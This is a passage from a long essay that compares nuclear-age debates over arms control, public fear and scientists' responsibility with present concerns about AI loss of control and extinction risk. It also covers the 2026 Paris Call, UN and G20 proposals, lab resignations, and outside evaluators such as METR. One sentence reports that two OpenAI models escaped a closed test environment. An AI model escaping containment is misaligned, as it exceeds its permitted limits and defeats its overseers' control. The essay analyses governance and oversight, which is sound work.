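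Even a real race does not make every risk worth taking. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who fear defeat might accept a chance of 10 per cent or more of losing control of AI. If three states each took an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Each state might consider its own risk tolerable, but everyone would face the combined risk. People who feared a German bomb feared what Germany would do with it, whereas the state that wins an AI race could cause the disaster by losing control of what it built.

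### Crowds and customers

Russell came to think that governments would not change unless their citizens made them. He helped to found the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which organised legal marches, and in 1960 the Committee of 100, which organised civil disobedience. Beard and Bronson quote his two reasons for the second group: newspapers were losing interest in the marches, and too many people believed that private citizens could do nothing. He argued that if everyone who opposed the government's policy joined in, they could make the policy impossible. In 1961, when he was 89, a court sent him to prison for a week.

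The Committee did not achieve its aim, and Britain still has nuclear weapons. Protest against fallout was probably more effective, since it helped create public pressure for the test-ban treaty of 1963. The treaty required governments to move their tests underground, which was much easier for them than giving up the bomb.

Groups such as PauseAI, founded in 2023, have demonstrated outside the offices of AI companies. They have some advantages over Russell because AI companies, unlike missile bases, depend on paying customers and on skilled staff who could easily find other work. But customers who rely on a product every day may not want to give it up, and protesters in London or San Francisco have little influence on a laboratory in Beijing. Critics of British disarmament fairly made the same complaint about Moscow. Protest cannot replace a treaty, though it can push a government towards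 one.

### The proposals of November 2026

By late 2026 heads of government were discussing the loss of control over AI as a practical problem. On 21 September leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France did not sign, but on 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

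In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the signatories agreed to develop common ways of testing advanced models, including for misalignment and loss of control, to publish findings that are not sensitive, and to warn each other about serious incidents. The companies also promised mechanisms for shutting down their own models, even during training and internal use. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussions. The declaration contains no shared limit on risk that would oblige anyone to stop, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked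 teeth.

Guterres wants something firmer, and at a summit in Barbados on 23 November he asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, testing and basic oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold the makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He compared AI to nuclear power, where accidents are the main worry, rather than to the bomb. That comparison suits a danger that may come from a product nobody meant to use as a weapon. But civil nuclear regulators can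 refuse to let a reactor start, and he did not propose giving anyone that power over an AI system.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced his plan on 30 November. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he hopes to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

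- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, the two governments missing from the Paris Call, so Burnham could reach them there, but either could block him. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

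None of these proposals would transfer ownership, limit the number of chips or forbid any system. They resemble the IAEA's system of declarations more than the Baruch Plan, and so far they have no inspectors with a right to enter. Unlike nuclear arms control, they also deal with what a machine might do against its owners' wishes, and for that they rely on people being able to notice the problem and switch the system off. But according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's own AI Security Institute told the government that present safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

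## Why do people fail to take the danger seriously, and does frightening them help?

Governments are unlikely to accept inspectors or limits unless enough people want them, and most people since 1945 have thought very little about extinction. Günther Anders thought this was the deepest part of the problem. He believed people had built something too large for their minds to take in.

### The Promethean gap

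Anders used the term "Promethean gap" for the distance between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel and answer for. In 1957 he gave rough limits for each ability. A person can repent the murder of one man and may be able to imagine the murder of ten, but "to destroy a hundred thousand people causes no difficulties whatsoever". He thought that modern people can do more than they can imagine, whereas people in earlier ages could imagine more than they could do. The legendary Faust, for example, suffered because he longed for things beyond his power.

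Anders thought the division of labour left the explosion with no author, and it widens the gap by hiding the result from each worker. The size of the result also removes a restraint. Anders put this as a rule: "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance." People normally hold back from killing because they picture the victim and feel horror in advance. When there are too many victims to picture, they feel no horror and nothing holds them back.

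Apocalypse blindness, the inability to grasp the danger of total destruction, arises because people do not notice failing to feel something the way they notice failing to lift a weight. Someone who cannot feel the death of a city stays calm, and may take his calm as a sign that he is safe. *Unworldliness* (Bolin, 2024) retells a fable Anders wrote about this, in which an evil gnome "cures" a blind man by making him blind to his own blindness.

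Anders also blamed ordinary habits. One was deference to experts. He thought that people who see the bomb as a matter for politicians and generals conclude that they may not meddle, then that they do not have to, and finally that they do not need to. Another was soothing language, such as the name "Operation Grandpa" for a hydrogen bomb explosion and the word "experiment" for tests whose fallout reached Japanese fishermen.

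The American novelist Wright Morris (1962) agreed that imagination was the obstacle, writing in *Partisan Review* that propaganda against war had always failed because people cannot imagine their own annihilation. But Glazer (1961), in *The Peace Movement in America*, thought the danger was easy to understand, and asked why the British peace movement attracted mass support when the American one did not. Anders's view makes this difference hard to explain, because a limit of the human mind should have affected both countries equally. The difference probably had more to do with politics.

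People also act on dangers they cannot feel. Nobody can sense a small dose of radiation or picture 10,000 deaths from heart disease, but engineers and governments can calculate the harm, so they shield reactors and tax tobacco. Anders distrusted such calculation because it treats every loss as finite and so possibly worth accepting. He may have been right about nuclear war, but calculation can lead people to act when their feelings do not.

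### The courage to be afraid

Many writers of the 1950s described their time as an age of fear. Anders called it the "Age of Inability to Fear" and thought people were far too calm. In 1956 he recommended what he called spiritual exercises, repeated attempts to stretch the imagination and the emotions until they matched what the weapons could do. He admitted that human feeling might have a fixed limit and thought that only trying would show whether it did. He also described how the attempt usually fails. A person tries to feel enough fear, finds that he cannot, and is more alarmed by this failure than by the bomb. Then he returns to everyday life, ashamed or relieved.

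Schell similarly wrote in *The fate of the Earth* that people might escape the hell of nuclear war only by first "descending into this hell in imagination". Anders also wanted his readers to spread their fear. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes his instruction to "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself".

Anders reversed Kant's famous advice to have the courage to use one's own understanding. As The Hedgehog Review (2003) explains, Kant thought that self-appointed guardians exaggerated danger to stop people from thinking for themselves. Anders instead faced guardians who told the public it had no right to be afraid, so he thought that being afraid now required the courage Kant had asked for.

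Jaspers called for an "enlightened fear", by which he did not mean panic. According to Bousquet, he distinguished the intellect, which strategists use to calculate about people and things from a distance, from reason, which involves the thinker in what he is thinking about. Jaspers hoped that greater public fear would move people from intellect to reason, but he warned that people who reach the limits of calculation may "plunge into irrationality" instead.

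Morgenthau wrote in *The Four Paradoxes of Nuclear Strategy* that people's thoughts and institutions still belonged to "an age that has passed". He had earlier warned against assuming that nuclear war was impossible because it would be absurd. The political theorist Alison McQueen, whom Bousquet cites, thinks Morgenthau was trying to create a "salutary fear", a fear that leads people to act well. Morgenthau never said this was his aim, and he doubted that people could change their consciousness by an act of will.

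Anders's diagnosis is hard to test because he treats calm as a symptom of blindness. A person who had studied the evidence carefully and judged nuclear war unlikely would look just as blind as someone who had never thought about it. Jonas's heuristics of fear has a related difficulty, since anyone using it also needs a way to tell a well-founded fear from a groundless one.

### Russell's objection

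Bertrand Russell already distrusted fear before Hiroshima. In a 1943 passage reproduced in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, he wrote that nobody can trust a person, a crowd or a nation to think sanely "under the influence of a great fear". Ten years later he added that fear often leads people to increase the danger they fear. *"Fear," pages 161–178* (2013), a summary of one of his chapters, describes his contrast between a morality of fear, which only tries to avoid disaster, and a morality of hope, which tries to create something good.

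The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found a clear example of what Russell meant. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he estimated that about 1,500 more Americans than usual died on the roads in the year after the 11 September 2001 attacks, because people afraid of flying drove instead.

Russell did not always follow his own advice. In a speech to the House of Lords in November 1945, he described a nightmare vision of St Paul's and the Houses of Parliament as heaps of rubble surrounded by corpses. He reprinted the speech in *Has Man a Future?* (1961) and recalled that all parties had listened with approval. But the agreement did not last, and people soon got used to the atom bomb. *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement* attributes the early peace movement's decline partly to the difficulty of sustaining a campaign based largely on fear.

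Russell and Anders disagreed less than it seems, because they often had different fears in mind. Anders wanted people to fear the bomb itself. Governments encouraged fear of the enemy, which was a reason to build more bombs, as the Americans did when they believed in the missile gap. It is hard to encourage one fear without the other. In October 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States must do everything it could to make sure there was never a nuclear war, which Anders would have welcomed, but also to have a deterrent, which he would not.

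### From psychic numbing to cognitive bias

In 1962 the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors in Hiroshima. Many told him that they had stopped feeling anything soon after the explosion, although they could see the dead and dying around them. Lifton called this psychic numbing and thought it had protected them from being overwhelmed. He later applied the idea to people who had only lived under the threat of an explosion. This is a large step, because the survivors had shut out something they saw, while most other people had seen nothing. Numbing also differs from Anders's gap, because a numbed person could feel the horror but keeps it out, whereas Anders thought nobody was capable of feeling horror on that scale.

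Eliezer Yudkowsky took a third approach in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), a companion to his chapter on AI in the same book. He described about ten errors that psychologists had found in experiments and how they could distort judgements about catastrophe. For instance, people judge an event unlikely if they cannot remember an example of it, and nobody can remember a human extinction. He also noticed that people who would never hurt a child may respond to talk of extinction by wondering whether humanity deserves to survive. He thought very large disasters set off a separate way of thinking, closer to myth than to ordinary concern for others.

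The error closest to Anders's argument is scope insensitivity, in which people's concern hardly changes with the size of a problem. Yudkowsky's best-known example comes from *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups of people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds.

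| Birds saved | Average amount people would pay |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 |
| 20,000 | $78 |
| 200,000 | $88 |

The number of birds rose a hundredfold, but the amount people would pay rose by only 10 per cent, an unusually small increase. When the economist Richard Carson reviewed studies of this type in 1997, he found that people in most of them would pay more for a larger benefit, though seldom in proportion. People also have limited money, so someone who would give $80 to save 2,000 birds cannot be expected to give $8,000 to save 200,000.

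David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues avoided that problem in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997) by asking people about money that wasn't their own. Participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people, but 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. In effect, people valued each life at about $1,100 in the first case and $100 in the second. The researchers called this "psychophysical numbing", adapting Lifton's term.

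Anders went further and claimed that people feel less as the number of victims grows. The evidence for this is much weaker. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a questionnaire, then gave them a chance to donate some of the money. People who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave an average of $2.38, while people who read statistics about millions gave $1.14. But in a meta-analysis of such experiments, *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (2016), Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of only 0.05. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect. It therefore seems that people's feelings don't keep up with the number of victims, but don't shrink as it grows either.

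Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested how people think about extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Much as Parfit had done, they asked people to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter of one British group saw a greater difference between the two catastrophes than between peace and the smaller one. When the researchers told another group that survivors would build a far better world, about three quarters saw it that way. Most people had apparently been thinking about the deaths rather than the future.

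This does not prove that the first group made a mistake. Psychologists can call an answer a bias only if they know the right answer, and philosophers disagree about the right answer here. The bird study has the same problem to a lesser extent, since a person might care about stopping cruelty rather than about the number of birds.

The move from Anders to Yudkowsky made the claims testable, and one of Anders's has already held up poorly. But it also narrowed the explanation to errors in thinking, which leaves out Anders's question of who had told the public that the bomb was none of its business. An engineer with perfect judgement would still see only his part of the work, and training him to reason better about large numbers would not change who gives him orders or who profits.

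Yudkowsky did include one error that depends on other people. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported it, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. If people look to each other to decide whether something is an emergency, each person's calm can keep the others calm. In Compact, Robert Bellafiore sees a similar danger in the common reassurance that people will get used to AI as they got used to earlier inventions. Anders feared exactly that, although people also get used to things because they turn out to be harmless.

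### Does fear change what people do?

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on fear appeals, messages meant to persuade people by frightening them. In a typical experiment, one group reads a frightening message about smoking or an infection, another reads a milder message or none, and the researchers compare what the groups then think, intend or do.

In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis of 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. That would put the average person in the frightened group ahead of about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was about 0.43 when the message also told people that they could do something about the danger, and 0.21 when it did not. They found no general tendency for fear to backfire, which counts against Russell. But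 most of the studies measured attitudes or intentions, and people often fail to do what they intend.

Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok used a stricter test in *Threatening Communication* (2013). They included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both how frightening the message was and how able people felt to respond, and six qualified. In these, more frightening messages changed behaviour only when people believed they could do something effective about the danger.

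In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students at Yale University booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Only 3 per cent of the students who received just a booklet went for a vaccination, compared with 28 per cent of those who also received a map of the campus health centre and help planning when to go. The more frightening booklet worked no better than the milder one, but some fear seemed necessary, because the plan had no effect on students who had not read about the disease.

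Nearly all this research is about health, where people can protect themselves by getting an injection or giving up cigarettes. They have no comparable way to protect themselves from nuclear war or a misaligned AI system. The results therefore support only part of what Anders wanted. Fear can help when people have something useful to do, but he offered his readers little beyond feeling more and warning others.

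### From private fear to political change

Bousquet objects that the nuclear existentialists never explained how private awakenings would lead to political change, and his objection applies here too. He thinks a citizen who becomes certain of nuclear death and cannot prevent it may well become fatalistic, so denial is an understandable way to cope. He also points out that nuclear strategists were already using fear for the opposite purpose, since deterrence works by frightening people.

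The criticism is persuasive, and recent events support it. Bousquet notes that polls recorded a surge in nuclear anxiety after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. No mass movement for disarmament followed. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* when it was broadcast in November 1983, but surveys taken before and after found little change in their views on arms policy.

Fear of fallout had a larger effect, adding to the public pressure for the test-ban treaty of 1963. Volunteers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth, and scientists found rising amounts of radioactive strontium in them. Parents could understand that harm without imagining the end of the world, and they could demand something specific, an end to open-air tests. They were more afraid for their children than for themselves. This resembles an idea Bousquet takes from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, that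 people should start from fear for others and responsibility for them rather than from fear of their own death.

### The statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field.

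The comparison uses people's existing fear of nuclear war to make an unfamiliar danger seem serious. Anders had warned against putting the bomb in any category because that made it one thing among others. The signatories had the opposite problem, since many people did not yet think of AI as dangerous. The sentence contains no probability and no claim that the three risks are equally large. It also contains no request for specific action. That made it easy for rival companies to sign, but research on fear appeals suggests it was unlikely to change much by itself.

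Polls suggest that the public accepted the message without giving it much weight. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61 per cent of Americans agreed that AI could threaten civilisation. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed the statement to about 2,400 Americans that June, 59 per cent agreed with it. But when it asked which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction, only 4 per cent chose AI, while 42 per cent chose nuclear war. This might be apocalypse blindness or a reasonable judgement by people who had heard one short warning and knew that nuclear weapons already existed.

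In a longer series of polls, worry about AI rose and then levelled off. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. The question covers jobs, privacy and much else, so it is only a rough guide to fear of extinction.

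Public attention to the danger surged again in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter, *AISN #81*. People who notice the danger may not believe in it or demand that governments act. World leaders put forward several proposals over the next two months, so frightened citizens may have had some influence, though governments had their own reasons to worry. But campaigners still lack an equivalent of the nuclear test ban, a first step small enough for governments to accept and large enough to reduce the danger. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want would require governments to control chips and research everywhere, while the 2023 statement asks only that they treat the risk as a priority.

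## What do people owe who build a technology they fear?

Most people who fear a technology can only press governments to restrain it, but the people building it can also object, leave or withhold their work. Scientists tried all of these in the 1940s, and AI researchers now face similar choices.

### Objecting from inside

In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory advised the US government on what to do with the bomb. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that scientists could no longer disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, as they once could. The seven knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware", and they thought this obliged them to speak.

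The Franck Report argued against bombing Japan without warning, whether or not countries could agree to control nuclear weapons. If an agreement was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed to reach it, so the United States should instead show the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. If no agreement was possible, an arms race would start as soon as anyone saw the bomb work, so the United States should put off even a demonstration and use the time to extend its lead.

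Officials also consulted four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They gave this advice while also saying that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems. Five days later the government's committee agreed to use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, according to a history published by OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office.

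Leo Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Truman directly. His first petition asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all during that phase of the war. It received 59 signatures in Chicago, and he rewrote it to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), had 70 signatures and asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the Allies had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

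Gest, who signed a copy at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, traces what happened to the petition in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. He later counted 67 signatures from Oak Ridge. Szilard handed over the Chicago sheets on 19 July, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent them by a roundabout route. They reached the Secretary of War's office on 1 August, while Truman was still in Europe, and an assistant put them in a secret file. The government kept the petition classified until 1958.

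Even if the petition had been delivered promptly, it might have changed little. On 26 July the Allies had published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan's prime minister had dismissed them. Truman could have claimed that he had met Szilard's condition, though the terms did not mention the bomb or the emperor's future. Szilard had made the condition easier to meet in order to gain signatures.

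### Leaving, advising and refusing

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the bomb project because he feared a German bomb. He left after learning that the Germans had given theirs up, and sailed for England on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled why colleagues with similar doubts stayed. Most of them wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Others expected it to save American lives, and some thought the project should stop but feared for their careers. He believed most scientists had no such doubts and were content to let others decide.

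Rotblat may not have left the project for reasons of conscience alone. When he first published his story in 1985, he warned that he had left out personal matters. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports biographer Andrew Brown's view that the project partly pushed Rotblat out. The British wanted to simplify a quarrel with Groves over foreign scientists, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. His wife was also trapped in Poland. Conscience may still have been a motive, but historians cannot tell how much it counted.

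By his own account, Rotblat's departure could not have influenced anyone at the time. When James Chadwick, the head of the British team, passed on Rotblat's wish to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a dossier of supposed evidence that Rotblat was a spy. The chief later conceded that the dossier was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The United States did not let Rotblat back in until 1964, according to the Nuclear Museum. He did his important work against the bomb later, through the Pugwash conferences.

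Oppenheimer stayed until the bomb was built and then tried to guide the government as an adviser. The General Advisory Committee (1949), which he chaired, met that October and unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that such a bomb "should never be produced", because its possible use against whole populations outweighed any military advantage. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing", but wanted the United States to invite other countries to renounce it too.

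The same report recommended producing more material for ordinary atomic bombs and developing them for battlefield use, so the committee was not against nuclear weapons in general. Truman still overruled the committee within three months. At a security hearing in 1954, a government lawyer asked Oppenheimer whether he had opposed only a crash programme. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he answered, "No. It opposed the program." The Atomic Energy Commission then withdrew his clearance, citing his character and associations, and he lost his place as an adviser.

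Oppenheimer had no power over the decision, but the physicist Herbert York, who had directed a laboratory that designed hydrogen bombs, later decided that the committee had been right (York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*). He thought the United States could have waited and still caught up in time if the Soviet Union had built the bomb first.

Norbert Wiener refused to share his work at all. When a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a wartime paper that might help in designing guided missiles, Wiener (1947) replied in *A Scientist Rebels* that the experience of the bomb scientists was a warning. He argued that a scientist who hands over such knowledge gives unlimited power to the people "whom he is least inclined to trust" with it. But he admitted that the researcher could get the paper elsewhere and that his own protest was only a matter of form. *Pure Science* (Fenwick,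 1947), an article in a Trotskyist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility".

Wiener soon stated the difficulty more sharply in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), an extract from his book *Cybernetics*. He argued that scientists who suppressed the new techniques would only leave them to the most irresponsible engineers. AI companies now use much the same argument to explain why they build what they fear, but Wiener concluded that scientists should explain the danger to the public and work in fields as far as possible from war.

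### Guilt without intention

Günther Anders was more interested in people who, unlike these men, did not know what they were working on, and he thought Claude Eatherly was one. On 6 August 1945, Eatherly flew the weather plane that reported that the sky over Hiroshima was clear enough for bombing. By the late 1950s he was in a psychiatric hospital in Texas after a series of petty crimes, and newspapers described him as broken by remorse. Anders wrote to him in 1959, and they published their letters as *Burning Conscience*.

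Anders told Eatherly that modern people can become "guiltlessly guilty". People usually judge guilt by intent, but Anders thought the bomb had no author because the labour was divided, and Eatherly had only reported on clouds. Anders had already written of the "infernal innocence" of those who took part in the Nazi exterminations, a phrase that Compact quotes. He did not think such innocence cleared anyone. "How should one repent 200,000?" he asked, but he thought people who discover what they have helped to do should accept responsibility for it, even if they cannot feel remorse on the right scale.

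Compact presents Eatherly's anguish as fact, but the journalist William Bradford Huie argued in *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964) that reporters and peace campaigners had largely created the story of the guilty pilot. Huie found little sign that Eatherly had expressed remorse before newspapers began writing about him, and thought he was more troubled by having missed the fame of the crew that dropped the bomb. Ronnie Dugger gave a more sympathetic account in *Dark Star* (1967). Eatherly's motives were probably mixed, and his illness makes them harder to establish.

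Anders's idea of guilt would still hold even if Huie were right, because it depends on what Eatherly did, not on how he felt. But Anders also cited Eatherly as proof that an ordinary man could respond properly to a crime of that size, and the evidence is too weak to support that.

The idea fits an electrician who wires an AI data centre without knowing what will be trained there, but not researchers who have said publicly that their work might kill everyone. They do not intend that result, but they cannot claim to be unaware of the risk, so their position is closer to Oppenheimer's than to Eatherly's.

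### From giving up research to making it safe

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, used the history of the bomb to argue for stopping certain research. His *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", dealt with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. All three might produce things that copy themselves, which a bomb cannot do, and Joy thought small groups could misuse these technologies without rare materials or large factories.

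He concluded from the Manhattan Project that research gathers momentum. The physicists had carried on after Germany's defeat, and he feared his own colleagues would do the same. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. He also wanted inspections to check that everyone complied, and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse dangerous work and report others who did it.

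Most later writers on AI risk rejected this. Bostrom argued in 2002 that nobody could make a ban completely reliable in a world of competing powers, at least for technologies that need no rare materials. He preferred to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. In his 2008 chapter on AI, Yudkowsky distinguished plans that require everyone to cooperate from plans that one determined group can carry out. A single defector can ruin the first kind, so he favoured a small group working out how to build a safe AI. These writers also wanted a safe superintelligence built because they expected it to cure diseases and remove other dangers, which was more than anyone had hoped for from the hydrogen bomb.

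Yudkowsky has since moved much closer to Joy's position. The treaty he and Soares proposed in 2025 needs nearly universal cooperation, and they proposed it because they no longer expected anyone to make superintelligence safe in time.

### The case for being at the frontier

Several leading AI companies began with the hope of developing AI safely. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) sets out the company's reasoning. It argues that powerful AI is probably coming whatever any one company does, and that researchers need the most capable models to study dangers that may appear only in them. Anthropic also reasons that a company with leading products can show its competitors that safety measures are practical, and that governments will listen to it.

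Many employees see their jobs similarly. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, describes his former colleagues' dilemma in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). If they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

The disagreement is about whether a careful company reduces the risk of disaster by joining the race more than it increases it by adding competition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careless company would build superintelligence with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and a careful one with a 10 per cent chance. If the careful company joins and is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk falls to 15 per cent. But if the extra competition makes both companies hurry and adds six percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk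 is 21 per cent, higher than if the careful company had stayed out. Nobody knows the real size of either effect.

Staff have also used their position to ask for restraint. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

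### The case for leaving

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (quoted in another Fortune article, 2026), while Anthropic's staff understood them but were locked in a race. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he left the industry altogether and thought the safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake.

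Two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic supported his description of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he says he believes the company "is trying its best" but does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon and Hubinger therefore disagree more about whether an employee can reduce the risk than about the risk itself.

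Yoshua Bengio sided with Coxon a month later in an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced. He granted that there are "real reasons to continue", above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to sell. In *Bengio* (Bengio, 2026), he also rejected the claim that America must get ahead of China, or one American company ahead of another, since none of them is ready to build such systems safely.

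Bengio admitted that he had once played down the risks so that he could keep doing work he loved, much as Rotblat's colleagues had put off their doubts until after the test. He also had something to gain from asking researchers to join efforts like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Unlike Joy, who asked researchers to give up the research, Bengio wants them to continue it in organizations without shareholders who expect a product.

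On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, and has weakened its promises. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The organisers pointed to the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally (Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*). More than 1,000 people signed within a week, and the share sale raised over $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

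The signatories agree about Anthropic but not about AI. They include Soares, who wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster progress. Their statement is strongest on the dropped commitment. Anyone who believes that careful people must stay at the frontier has a reason never to stop alone, because stopping would let someone else take the lead. This reasoning may be correct, but it means that outsiders cannot tell a careful company from a reckless one by whether it stops.

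### Dismissals and outside evaluators

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

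The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed.

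Within weeks both companies had given outside evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees would have much the same access as its own staff. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but cannot block publication. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

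The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because an examiner works for a regulator that can close the bank, and METR has no such power. But the agreements address a problem Benton identified. He doubts governments will find the will to restrain AI companies while nobody outside can see what they are doing, and he left Anthropic to join METR for that reason.

### What changed decisions?

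The atomic scientists had nothing like METR. The army decided who could know about the bomb, and Franck's report carried a warning that sharing it with unauthorised people was a crime. Coxon could publish his reasons on the day he resigned, while Rotblat waited 40 years. But the atomic scientists had the advantage of addressing a government that could order the work to stop. AI researchers have to persuade companies that fear their rivals, and many of the researchers own shares that would lose value if their company stopped.

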